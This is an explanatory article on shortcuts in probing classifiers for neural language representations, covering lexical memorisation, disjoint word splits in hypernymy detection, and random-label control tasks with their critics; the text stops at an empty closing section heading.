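# Shortcuts in probing tasks: word overlap between training and test data, and how to prevent it

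## What a probe is and how it can score well without finding the property

A probe, sometimes called a diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal representations to test whether they carry some property. In work on language, the property is usually simple, such as a word's part of speech or the tense of a sentence. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, tentatively dates the first studies of this kind to 2015 and attributes their appeal to the opacity of neural networks. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers that nobody can read directly, but researchers can use a probe to test it for one specific property.

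A well-known weakness of probing is that a probe can score well without finding the property, most simply by memorising which label goes with which word. Its score then looks the same as that of a probe that did find the property. Whether this can happen depends a good deal on how the experimenter chose the examples.

### The parts of a probing experiment

The network under study, called the encoder, turns text into vectors, which are lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers. These vectors are its representations. Some encoders produce one vector per word, and others produce a single vector for the whole sentence. In Belinkov's notation, the encoder is a function f, and the probe is a second function g that maps a vector from one of f's layers to a predicted label z. The researcher collects examples with known labels, trains the probe on some of them (the training set) while keeping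 the encoder frozen, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest (the test set).

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, tested whether a sentence vector carries the tense of the main verb. They used translation systems that read an English sentence word by word and compress it into 1,000 numbers before producing French or German. They labelled sentences as past or non-past, fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to the vectors of 9,000 sentences, and tested it on another 1,000. It was right about 95% of the time. When they repeated the test on autoencoders, networks that learn only to copy their input, the classifier did about as well as always guessing the more common tense. These results suggest that learning to translate makes an encoder store tense. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into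 a single $&!#\* vector*, adopted the tense task for their ten-task suite, now distributed with the SentEval toolkit. They write that if the classifier succeeds, the encoder is storing readable tense information in its vectors.

The target word is the word that carries the property. In "She walked home because the buses had stopped", the target word for the tense task is "walked". A word type is a distinct word form, and a word token is one occurrence of it, so forty sentences with "walked" as their main verb contain forty target tokens of a single type. Data set size is measured in tokens, but a probe that memorises has to store only the types, which are far fewer.

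### Two routes to a correct answer

Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, distinguish two ways a probe can succeed. A probe for tense generalises if it picks out something that the vectors of past-tense sentences have in common, whatever the verb. In lexical memorisation, the probe instead identifies the word "walked" from the vector and gives the label "past" that it has stored for that word. This works even if the vector contains no information about tense, as long as the probe can tell one verb from another.

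Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, showed that a classifier can score well just by memorising words. They first tested word embeddings, the fixed vectors that a French translation encoder looks up for each word before it processes any context. They gave a meaningless binary label to a random half of the vocabulary and trained classifiers to predict it from these vectors. Because the same words occurred in the training and test data, a linear classifier reached 86% and a non-linear one 98%.

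To fix this, they divided the 30,000-word vocabulary in two, trained on tokens from one half and tested on tokens from the other, and repeated this with five different divisions. With these splits, a probe for real verb tense did no better on the word embeddings than always guessing the most common tense, but it did clearly better than that baseline on the vectors that the encoder computes in context.

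Most experiments split the examples into training and test sets at random, so common verbs such as "said" and "was" appear in both. This guards against a probe that has memorised whole sentences, but not against one that has memorised individual words. For any verb in both sets, memorising its label gives the same answer as finding the property, and you can't tell from the overall test accuracy which the probe did.

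People who use probes take a high score to show what the model has learned, and they use it to compare layers, models, or training methods. If the probe got that score by memorizing a list of verbs, their conclusions are based on the probe's training data.

### Why context does not hide the word

This problem affects encoders that take context into account as well as fixed word embeddings. Such an encoder gives "walked" a different vector in every sentence, so a probe can't memorise a label for one fixed vector. Rosa and colleagues accept that this makes memorising harder but say that the word's identity remains strongly encoded. Later evidence supports them, with some variation between encoders.

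Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear classifiers on vectors from 25 language models to identify a word's lexeme, the dictionary entry behind its form ("walk" for "walked"). At the last layer, where context has had the most chance to change the vector, the classifier was right 50.7% of the time for BERT Base, a small model from 2018, 74.9% for Llama 3 8B and 78.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are high for a choice among so many lexemes. The same kind of classifier identified the word's inflection, which includes past tense, with 95 to 96% accuracy from the last layer of the same three models. A probe could therefore use the same vector either to read the inflection or to recognise the word and recall its label, and the inflection score alone doesn't show which it did. Li and Subramani check for memorising separately, by retraining the probe on random labels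 (a control task).

How easily a probe can recover the word varies with depth. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover the input token from each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, and their performance partly recovered after that. A word's identity can also be recovered from the vectors of other words in the sentence. Klafka and Ettinger, in *Spying on your neighbors* (2020), used probes to identify the subject noun of five-word sentences from the vector of each word. The probes could identify the noun from its own vector in every encoder tested, most reliably in BERT, and in BERT they could also identify it from the vectors of the other words.

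A probe can often identify individual words from a sentence vector, but its accuracy depends on the encoder. Conneau and colleagues built a task in which the probe must identify which one of 1,000 mid-frequency words a sentence contains. Its accuracy was 87.3% on a recurrent encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 88.8% on an untrained encoder with the same architecture, random weights and ready-made word vectors as input. On an autoencoder of the same design, its accuracy was only 17.5%. A vector may still contain information about a word that the probe fails to identify. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes a 2023 attack by Morris and colleagues that, in its strongest setting, rebuilt 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings.

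*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the transformer language models now in general use, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a negligibly small set of weights. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation has probability zero of landing in the negligible set, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

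The theorem concerns what the vector contains, which can be far more than a simple probe can extract, so it matters more as probes grow stronger. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough examples could learn any task from it. Even so, studies have probed vectors for properties of a word without asking how much of the word itself the vector still represents, an omission that *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) criticizes.

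### What a lookup table would score

How much could memorising be worth? Imagine a probe that does nothing else. For every verb in the training set it stores the commonest label, and when it meets an unknown verb it guesses. Let s be the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, c the rate at which stored labels are right, and g the rate at which guesses are right. Then

accuracy = s·c + (1 − s)·g

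Suppose that 95% of test tokens have familiar verbs, and that the stored labels are right for 98% of those tokens. Some labels will be wrong because forms such as "put" and "read" serve for both past and present, and because the probe will sometimes misidentify the word. If the two tenses are equally common, a guess is right half the time. The lookup table then scores 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 95.6%. If only 80% of tokens had familiar verbs, it would still score 88.4%. Hewitt and Liang give the same expression with c set to 1, meaning that stored labels are always right, as the ceiling for a probe that can only memorise. With 95% familiar verbs, that ceiling is 97.5%.

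So a lookup table could produce a score like the one that Shi and colleagues reported. They describe no step to keep verbs from recurring across their two sets, and Conneau and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether they controlled for this. The comparison with autoencoders shows that something is easier to read from the translation vectors, but that something could be the verb itself. Among the recurrent encoders of Conneau and colleagues that are closest in design to those of 2016, the translation encoders scored 53 to 56% on the 1,000-word task and the autoencoder scored 23%, as one would expect if translation encoders simply keep words easier to read. These results don't show that the 2016 probe memorised verbs, but the experiment can't exclude it.

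A disjoint target split can distinguish a lookup table from a probe that reads tense from the vector. The researcher divides the examples so that no target word in the test set was a target word in training. The share s drops to zero, so the lookup table can only guess, and its accuracy falls from 95.6% to 50%. The probe that reads tense loses little accuracy because it doesn't rely on having seen the verb in training.

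The split is harder to arrange when every word in a text is a target, as in part-of-speech tagging. Rosa and colleagues note that the training and test sets must then consist of full sentences, which unavoidably share most of their common words, and that the remaining unseen words are mostly rare and so unrepresentative. The difficulty largely disappears when each example has only one target. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for how often a given letter occurs in a word. They split their data by word type, so that no word appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

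### Three things that "shortcut" can mean

Memorising target words is one of three faults called shortcuts. A disjoint target split, in which the training and test sets share no target words, does not remove the other two, but researchers who use such a split sometimes write as if it removed all three.

A surface cue elsewhere in the input can predict the label. English sentences tend to keep to one tense, so in "She said that he was tired" the verb "was" points to the same answer as the target word "said". In the tense task of Conneau and colleagues, the main verb's tense is also the majority tense of the whole sentence in 95.2% of test sentences. A probe that only counted past and present verbs would nearly always be right, even when the main verb was absent from its training data. It would detect tense in a sense, but it would not identify the main verb, which is half of the task. Sentence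 length can also be a cue. Longer sentences usually have deeper parse trees, so a probe for tree depth can rely on length unless the experimenter samples sentences in a way that removes this correlation, as Conneau and colleagues did.

A probe can also score well by using artefacts, which are traces that the making of the data set leaves in the examples or their labels. In one task in the same suite, the probe must detect whether two adjacent words in a sentence have been swapped. Swapping words at random produces pairs that hardly ever occur in English, and a classifier that used only word and word-pair statistics, with no encoder, scored 63.8%, where chance is 50%.

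Errors in the labels can also inflate a probe's score. An automatic parser labelled sentences for subject number (singular or plural), and a hand check of 200 test sentences found 88% of the labels correct. A probe that recognised subject number perfectly should therefore agree with the labels about 88% of the time. But a probe on an encoder trained to reproduce the same parser's output agreed with them 95.1% of the time. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the encoder having learned the parser's mistakes.

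When altering sentences creates the artefact, experimenters usually guard against it with a matched distractor. This is a wrong or altered item chosen to equal the original on some nuisance feature, such as how often the neighbouring words occur together. It protects against the features the experimenter thought of matching, but not necessarily against others.

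## Experiments on word pairs: where the problem and the disjoint split came from

The disjoint target split comes from a task on pairs of individual words. A classifier receives the vectors of two words, x and y, and has to decide whether x entails y, as "cat" entails "animal". If y names a category that x belongs to, linguists call y a hypernym of x, and most of this research is called hypernymy detection. The researchers mainly wanted to extend dictionaries and taxonomies automatically, but they nearly always used the same set-up as a probe. The word vectors were ready-made and summarised the contexts in which each word occurs in a large body of text.

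### Early suspicions

In 2014 two groups reported good results with classifiers of this kind, and both worried about what the classifiers had learned. In *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014) pointed out that a classifier trained on "cat is an animal" and "dog is an animal" can do well by accepting any pair that ends in "animal". They added two checks. The first was a classifier given only the vector of y, which should fail if the task depends on both words. The second replaced every word's vector with 1,000 random numbers, so that any success had to come from the training pairs.

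Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, trained classifiers on BLESS, a data set that pairs 200 concrete nouns with their hypernyms, their parts, their siblings ("dog" and "cat") and random nouns. Their best classifier chose the right relation out of these four 84% of the time, against a baseline of 46%. *Instantiation* (2018), a later paper on a related task, credits them with the method of keeping every test word out of the training data. According to Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, an earlier classifier that had looked very successful did extremely poorly once the training and test data shared no words.

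### A classifier that sees only a word's identity

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, tested the suspicion on five data sets. Besides BLESS, they used a hand-annotated set of similar nouns (Kotlerman), a set of hypernym pairs whose negative examples are the same words reshuffled (Baroni), a crowdsourced set covering 79 relations (Turney) and a set of nouns from medical text (Levy). They built nine kinds of word vector and represented each word pair (x, y) in four ways: the two vectors joined end to end, the difference y − x, x alone, and y alone. They trained logistic regressions and support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest-margin boundary, on each representation.

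They first split each data set at random, with 70% of pairs for training, 5% for tuning and 25% for testing. They then trained a classifier on only the identity of y, without any word vectors. They coded each word as a row of zeros with a one in the position reserved for that word. In this code, "animal" is no more similar to "mammal" than to "spoon", so the classifier can only memorise.

On BLESS this classifier reached an F1 of 0.960. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted pairs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepts). When Levy and colleagues added the real word vectors to the input, the score stayed at 0.960. A classifier can do well on BLESS by memorising category words because they recur so often. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) counted only 129 different category words among 1,185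 hypernym pairs.

### Splitting the vocabulary and losing half the pairs

To prevent memorising, Levy and colleagues divided the words instead of the pairs. They assigned each word in a data set at random to a training vocabulary or a test vocabulary. A pair went into the training set if both its words were training words, and into the test set if both were test words. They discarded every mixed pair, because it would have put a training word in the test set or a test word in the training set. This method, called the lexical split, removed about half of each data set.

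The loss follows from simple probability. Suppose that each word lands in the training vocabulary with probability p, independently of the others. Both words of a pair are training words with probability p², and both are test words with probability (1 − p)². The expected share of pairs kept is therefore

share kept = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.5, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so half the pairs are lost, as happened to Levy and colleagues. With p = 0.7, it gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the researcher loses 42% of the pairs and has only 9% of the original number to test on. An even split loses the most pairs, while a more uneven one keeps more but leaves a smaller test set. The formula gives an average over many random divisions. In a data set where "animal" occurs in a large share of the pairs, the result of a single division can be far from that average.

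Even more pairs are lost if the validation set, which is used to tune the models' settings, also gets its own vocabulary. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) split the data this way, whereas Levy and colleagues had taken the validation set from the training part. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan had noticed that if the validation and training sets share words, tuning favours the settings that memorise best, and the model then does worse on the test set than it could. Their split kept 28,295 of 70,679 pairs, or 40%, which is close to what chance predicts. To get pairs in the ratio 70 to 25 to 5, the vocabulary has to be divided in the ratio of the square roots of those numbers, roughly 54%, 32% and 14%. The expected share of pairs kept is the sum of the squares of these shares, or 41%.

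*Instantiation* describes a way to keep every pair in the evaluation by splitting the test data into many small folds and, for each fold, removing from the training and validation data any pair that shares a word with that fold. If a fold contains George Washington paired with "President of the United States", every other pair with either term is left out of training for that fold. This takes more computation because each fold needs its own classifier.

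### What was left on the lexical split

The table gives the F1 scores that Levy and colleagues reported. The cosine column is for a method with almost no training, which accepts a pair if the angle between the two word vectors is below a cut-off chosen on the validation set. The last column gives the calculated F1 of a classifier that accepts every pair. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share q of positive pairs, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q).

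| Data set | Pairs (positive) | Random split: identity of y | Random split: identity plus word vectors | Lexical split: best classifier | Lexical split: vector of y alone | Lexical split: cosine | Accepting every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 2,940 (30%) | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 14,547 (9%) | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.168 |
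| Baroni | 2,770 (50%) | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.667 |
| Turney | 1,692 (54%) | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| Levy (medical) | 12,602 (7%) | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

On BLESS the best score fell from 0.960 to 0.665, and a classifier that saw only the vector of y came within three points of it. In four of the five data sets, the classifier that saw only y scored less than five points below the best method. A classifier that had learned how two words relate should score much lower when it sees only one of them.

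The evidence for memorising is weaker on the other four data sets than on BLESS, since their best scores fell by only three to five points between the two splits. On three of them (Kotlerman, Baroni and Turney), the word-identity classifier did worse than accepting every pair would have done, so its F1 is poor evidence that memorising helps there. This is expected for the Baroni set, whose negative examples reuse the category words of its positive ones. The case for memorising therefore rests mostly on BLESS, with some support from the medical set. If the share of positives in the test set stayed about the same, no trained classifier beat accepting every pair on the lexical split of the Kotlerman or Turney set, which means those classifiers had learned very little.

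The lexical split also cut the training data from 70% of the pairs to about a quarter, so some of the drop on BLESS may come from the smaller training set.

### Why the classifiers accept "banana is an animal"

Levy and colleagues proposed that, on the lexical split, the classifiers were learning whether y is a prototypical hypernym, meaning a word that looks like the name of a category, rather than how x relates to y. To a lesser extent, they proposed, the classifiers were also learning whether x looks like an instance of something.

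To test this, they took the positive pairs in the test set, separated the instance words from the category words, and recombined them into pairs that were not among the original positives, such as (banana, animal). Nearly all such pairs are false. They then compared each classifier's recall on the true pairs with its false positive rate on the mismatched ones, which they called match error. Over all the data sets and configurations, the fitted line was

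match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would typically also accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. A few of the recombined pairs may be true by accident. For example, if (cat, animal) and (dog, mammal) are both in the test set, the true pair (cat, mammal) counts as a mismatch. But these accidents are unlikely to explain why the two rates are so close. The test words were all new to the classifier, so it made this mistake without having memorised any of them.

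For linear classifiers the algebra explains the result. A support vector machine classifies a new pair (x, y) by comparing it with stored training pairs (xₛ, yₛ) through a function called the kernel. With a linear kernel and the two vectors joined end to end, the comparison is

K = x·xₛ + y·yₛ

where the dot product measures how similar two vectors are. With the difference y − x as input, it becomes

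K = x·xₛ + y·yₛ − x·yₛ − y·xₛ

Both formulas compare the new words with the training words, but neither contains the term x·y, which would compare the new words with each other. The classifier therefore cannot detect whether "banana" and "animal" are related.

Roller and Erk put the same point more simply. A linear classifier on joined vectors gives each pair a score of the form a(x) + b(y), one number for each word, and accepts the pair if the total is high enough. It follows that

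score(cat, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(cat, fruit) + score(banana, animal)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is above twice the threshold, so at least one of the false pairs on the right must be above the threshold as well. No amount of training data can change this.

Levy and colleagues say that polynomial kernels have the same flaw, but the algebraic argument is weaker for them. Squaring the kernel produces products of x·xₛ and y·yₛ, and a classifier could in principle build x·y from a suitable weighted sum of these. However, the quadratic classifiers also accepted mismatched pairs, which is evidence that they share the flaw.

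Levy and colleagues then tried to repair the method with a kernel that includes x·y explicitly. The slope of match error against recall fell from 0.935 to 0.618, so the classifiers began to reject some mismatches. Their F1 hardly improved on most of the data sets. It rose from 0.665 to 0.687 on BLESS and from 0.769 to 0.859 on the Baroni set, and it fell on the Turney set. They suspected that the vectors might not contain the missing information. When text contains "animals such as cats", the vector of "animal" records that "such" often follows it, and the vector of "cat" records that "such" often comes before it, but neither vector records that the two words occurred in the same phrase.

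### The objection that a random split is more realistic

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan published results on both splits but made the random one their primary data set. They argue that in the usual application, a system has already seen one or both words of a new pair separately. Knowing that "animal" is often a hypernym is then useful, and in their view a lexical split discards that knowledge to test a situation that rarely arises.

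This is a good argument for someone building a taxonomy, because the best test of a system uses words with the same distribution as in actual use. The argument is much weaker for a probe, because how often "animal" was a correct answer in training is not evidence about the vectors.

Their results also show that the drop in score from the random split to the lexical one is a poor measure of memorising. The best classifier trained on word vectors alone dropped from an F1 of 0.746 to 0.637, but SLQS, an unsupervised formula that compares how general two words are, also dropped, from 0.589 to 0.464. SLQS can't memorise individual words, because its only adjustable parts were a threshold and a limit on the number of contexts, both tuned on the validation set. Its loss of 12.5 points suggests that the lexical test set was harder, or that the tuning transferred badly.

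The same study included HypeNET, a neural network that reads the grammatical paths connecting x and y in sentences where both occur. Combined with word vectors, it scored 0.901 on the random split and 0.700 on the lexical split. A version that used only the paths fell from 0.761 to 0.660, which Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute to over-generalising. On the random split, the network had learned specific patterns such as "X is Y published", which suits magazines. With fewer words to learn from, it relied on "X is Y", which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem".

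Comparing how far different methods fall on the same two splits is safer, since they all face the same change in test pairs and training size. *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018) reports one model that lost 11.5% between a random and a lexical split of pairs from WordNet, a large hand-built dictionary of word relations. Models that used the dictionary definitions of the two words mostly changed by no more than 2 to 3%. Smaller training sets can't easily explain that gap, so the model with the larger loss probably depended more on recognising words.

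Researchers continued to use lexical splits to test generalisation. In *Relational Word Embeddings*, Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019) evaluated their vectors on the lexical split of HyperLex, a data set in which people rated how strongly one word is a type of another. Their best model's predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.39, while some published results on the random split were above 0.50.

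### Learning a region instead of a word

In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg repeated the comparison with a lexical split that discarded fewer pairs, only around 30%, and put about 90% of the rest into training. They found that the trained classifiers' scores did not fall dramatically, and they suggest that the large falls in the 2015 study came from its small training sets.

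This result is less decisive than it sounds, because they report it in one sentence and give no scores for the lexical split. Their main measure was also average precision over the 100 pairs that a classifier ranks highest, which is more forgiving than F1 because a classifier can do well on it and still do badly on the less obvious pairs. Their second piece of evidence comes from a balanced data set that Weeds and colleagues had built so that every word occurs only once in each position. The best classifier still reached an average precision of 0.873 on this data set, where a pure memoriser should be near chance.

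A classifier can succeed on words it has never seen without relating the words in each pair to each other. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg propose that it does this by learning a region of the vector space where typical category words lie. For example, "device" was in the BLESS training set and "appliance" was in the test set. Their vectors are close together, so a classifier that has learned to accept "device" will accept "appliance" too.

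Roller and Erk had found something similar when they examined a trained classifier. The part of a linear classifier that scores y is a vector, so they could look for the vocabulary words closest to it. Very few of these words came from the data set, whereas most should have if the classifier had memorised its training data. For BLESS, the closest words were "goods", "lifeform", "item", "equipment" and "herbivore". "Such as" dominated the contexts closest to the same vector. The classifier had learned to detect words that often come before "such as" in text, which category names do whether or not they were in the training data.

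This is better than memorising because it uses information in the vectors, but it still doesn't tell the classifier whether x belongs to y. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg showed this by adding 139 switched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), to a BLESS test set of hypernym pairs and random pairs. The best of their trained classifiers labelled 121 of the switched pairs as hypernym pairs, and its average precision fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of an unsupervised measure that compares the contexts of the two words rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

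A disjoint split thus stops a classifier from recalling an item's label, but the classifier can still rely on the labels of similar items. Suppose the training sentences for a tense task come from novels, where verbs of speaking such as "said", "replied" and "whispered" are nearly always in the past tense. A probe might learn to label all verbs of speaking as past. It would then label an unseen "muttered" correctly and "mutters" incorrectly, but if the test sentences also come from novels, they will contain few cases of "mutters" to reveal the error.

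Whether a neighbourhood counts as a shortcut depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is only that word vectors encode which words name categories, the probe should find the neighbourhood of category words. Relying on that neighbourhood is a shortcut if the claim is that the vectors encode which things belong to which category. Testing this second claim requires examples where the neighbourhood gives the wrong answer, and a lexical split doesn't supply them.

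Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, trained classifiers to recognise relations such as whole and part, or present and past tense, from the difference between two word vectors. Although the training and test words were disjoint, the precision of the ordinary classifiers fell rapidly when the researchers added random word pairs to the test set, up to five times its original size.

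They then retrained the classifiers with two kinds of negative example. One kind reversed the order of a true pair, and the other replaced one word of a true pair with a word from another pair in the same relation, as in (banana, animal). The replacement is just as typical of its position as the original, so a classifier that only checks whether each word looks right can't reject the new pair. This second kind is an early example of a matched distractor. Their classifiers could learn to reject such pairs because their kernel includes x·y. With both kinds of negative in training, precision on the split vocabulary dropped only slightly as the random pairs were added.

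The drawback was much lower recall on the split vocabulary. In a separate test without the split, the distractors raised precision for the whole-part relation from 0.13 to 0.95 but lowered recall from 0.96 to 0.84. For hypernyms, where precision was already 0.95, they lowered the overall F1 from 0.93 to 0.91.

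## Random-label control tasks and the dispute about them

Splitting the data so that no word appears in both the training and test sets prevents a probe from relying on memorised words, but such a split is hard to arrange in part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang proposed keeping the original split and measuring how much the probe can memorise. A flexible enough probe could in principle learn any task from a representation that loses no information, so a high score might reflect the probe's ability to learn more than the contents of the vectors.

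### How a control task works

A control task has the same inputs and the same set of labels as the real task, but the labels are random. The researcher first draws a label at random for each word type in the vocabulary, then goes through the corpus and gives every token the label of its type, whatever the context. For a five-word sentence the result might look like this:

| | They | walk | the | same | walk |
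|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | pronoun | verb | determiner | adjective | noun |
| Control label | noun | preposition | verb | noun | preposition |

In the real task "walk" has two labels, because it is a verb in one place and a noun in the other. In the control task it is labeled a preposition everywhere in the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang drew the control labels in proportion to how often each of their 45 tags occurs in text, so that both tasks have roughly the same mix of labels.

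The encoder finished training before anyone drew the random labels, so its vectors can't contain them. A probe can only predict them by lexical memorisation. Its accuracy is therefore at most that of a lookup table with the correct label for every word type in the training data. Such a table is right on every test token whose type occurred in training and performs at chance on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang combine the two scores into one number:

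selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task. Since it is poor at memorising arbitrary pairs of words and labels, memorisation is less likely to explain its score on the real task.

### What Hewitt and Liang measured

They tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using newspaper text that linguists had annotated by hand. The probes performed part-of-speech tagging and dependency edge prediction, which means identifying the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. For the control version of dependency edge prediction, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

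The table gives accuracies in per cent, first with default settings and then with settings that Hewitt and Liang chose by hand to raise selectivity. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of vectors.

| Probe | Tagging: real | Tagging: control | Selectivity | Edges: real | Edges: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
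| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, chosen | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, chosen | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, chosen | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer score almost the same on the real tagging task, but on the control task the probe with the hidden layer scores more than 21 points higher. It can learn an almost complete list of arbitrary word labels, and this difference between the probes is not visible from the real tagging scores alone.

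Control accuracy measures what a probe can memorise. A probe that could have memorised the real tags may still have learned them some other way, so selectivity doesn't measure how much of the score was achieved without memorisation. The opposite mistake is also possible, because real tags are not arbitrary. Nouns tend to have vectors near those of other nouns, so a probe that is bad at storing random labels may still easily learn which words are usually nouns.

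The edge results need even more care, because the control task of storing one of three rules for each word is easier than the real task of finding a word's grammatical head. A selectivity of −0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the probe found no grammar in the vectors.

### Limiting the probe

Several restrictions raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task. For tagging, the most effective was shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised the one-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. A plausible reason is that ten units are enough to distinguish nouns from verbs but too few to distinguish thousands of individual words. Limiting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix, which creates a similar bottleneck, also helped.

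Training on fewer sentences worked for tagging, as one would expect if a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list. For dependency edges, however, it seriously reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better there, but only at certain strengths.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 for the one-layer tagging probe and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the two-layer probe, but raised it from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear edge probe. Dropout is meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and when the same words occur in both sets, a probe can narrow that gap just as well by memorising a list of words as by learning a rule.

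Restricting the probe can also hide information that the representation contains. The probes with hidden layers still scored higher on the real edge task in most settings, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), a linear classifier could not extract the letters of a token from its embedding at all, so the researchers switched to a non-linear probe.

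### A different ranking of layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and took this to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang found the same small difference with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer and helps with tagging.

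A linear probe scored 96.3% on the output of an untrained encoder, a recurrent network with random weights that took ELMo's ready-made word vectors as input. This was almost as high as its score on the second layer of the trained model, so by accuracy alone, ELMo's training on billions of words appears to have added very little. But control accuracy was 75.7% for the untrained encoder, giving a selectivity of only 20.6, compared with 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. If words are harder to recognise in the second layer and the probe tags them just as well, it is probably using something other than word identity. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody checked which features the probe used.

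### The case for the strongest probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to almost every part of this approach. They point out that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table, which needs no learning. A control task also removes the ambiguity of real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. They therefore consider it a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language.

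This seems to me a weak criticism of the measurement, because Hewitt and Liang built the task so that it could be solved only by memorising, and a test of memorising doesn't have to resemble language.

The objection is stronger against using selectivity to choose a probe, because this favours probes that memorise poorly. Pimentel and colleagues question why that would be desirable, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

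Their own proposal starts from a definition. Let T be a word's tag and R its vector. They define what a probe should measure as the mutual information between the two:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the tags, the average number of bits needed to tell someone a word's tag if they know only how common each tag is. H(T | R) is the average number of bits still needed if that person has also seen the word's vector. The difference is the average number of bits the vector provides about the tag.

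Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but every probe gives an upper limit on it. A probe assigns a probability to each tag, and its cost on a word is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. The average cost, called the cross-entropy, equals H(T | R) plus an error that is never negative. It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

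In their English data, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and a deep probe on multilingual BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the vectors supply at least 3.38 bits, or 94% of the total. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would give a lower limit of 3.01 bits, which is also true but less informative. They therefore advise using the most accurate probe available, however complex. Under this definition, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding the property.

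Hewitt and Liang noticed that their probe with a hidden layer often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that the probe was combining separate cues for "plural" and "name" in a way that misrepresents ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this more complex probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe is more likely to mislead.

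### Subtracting what the word alone reveals

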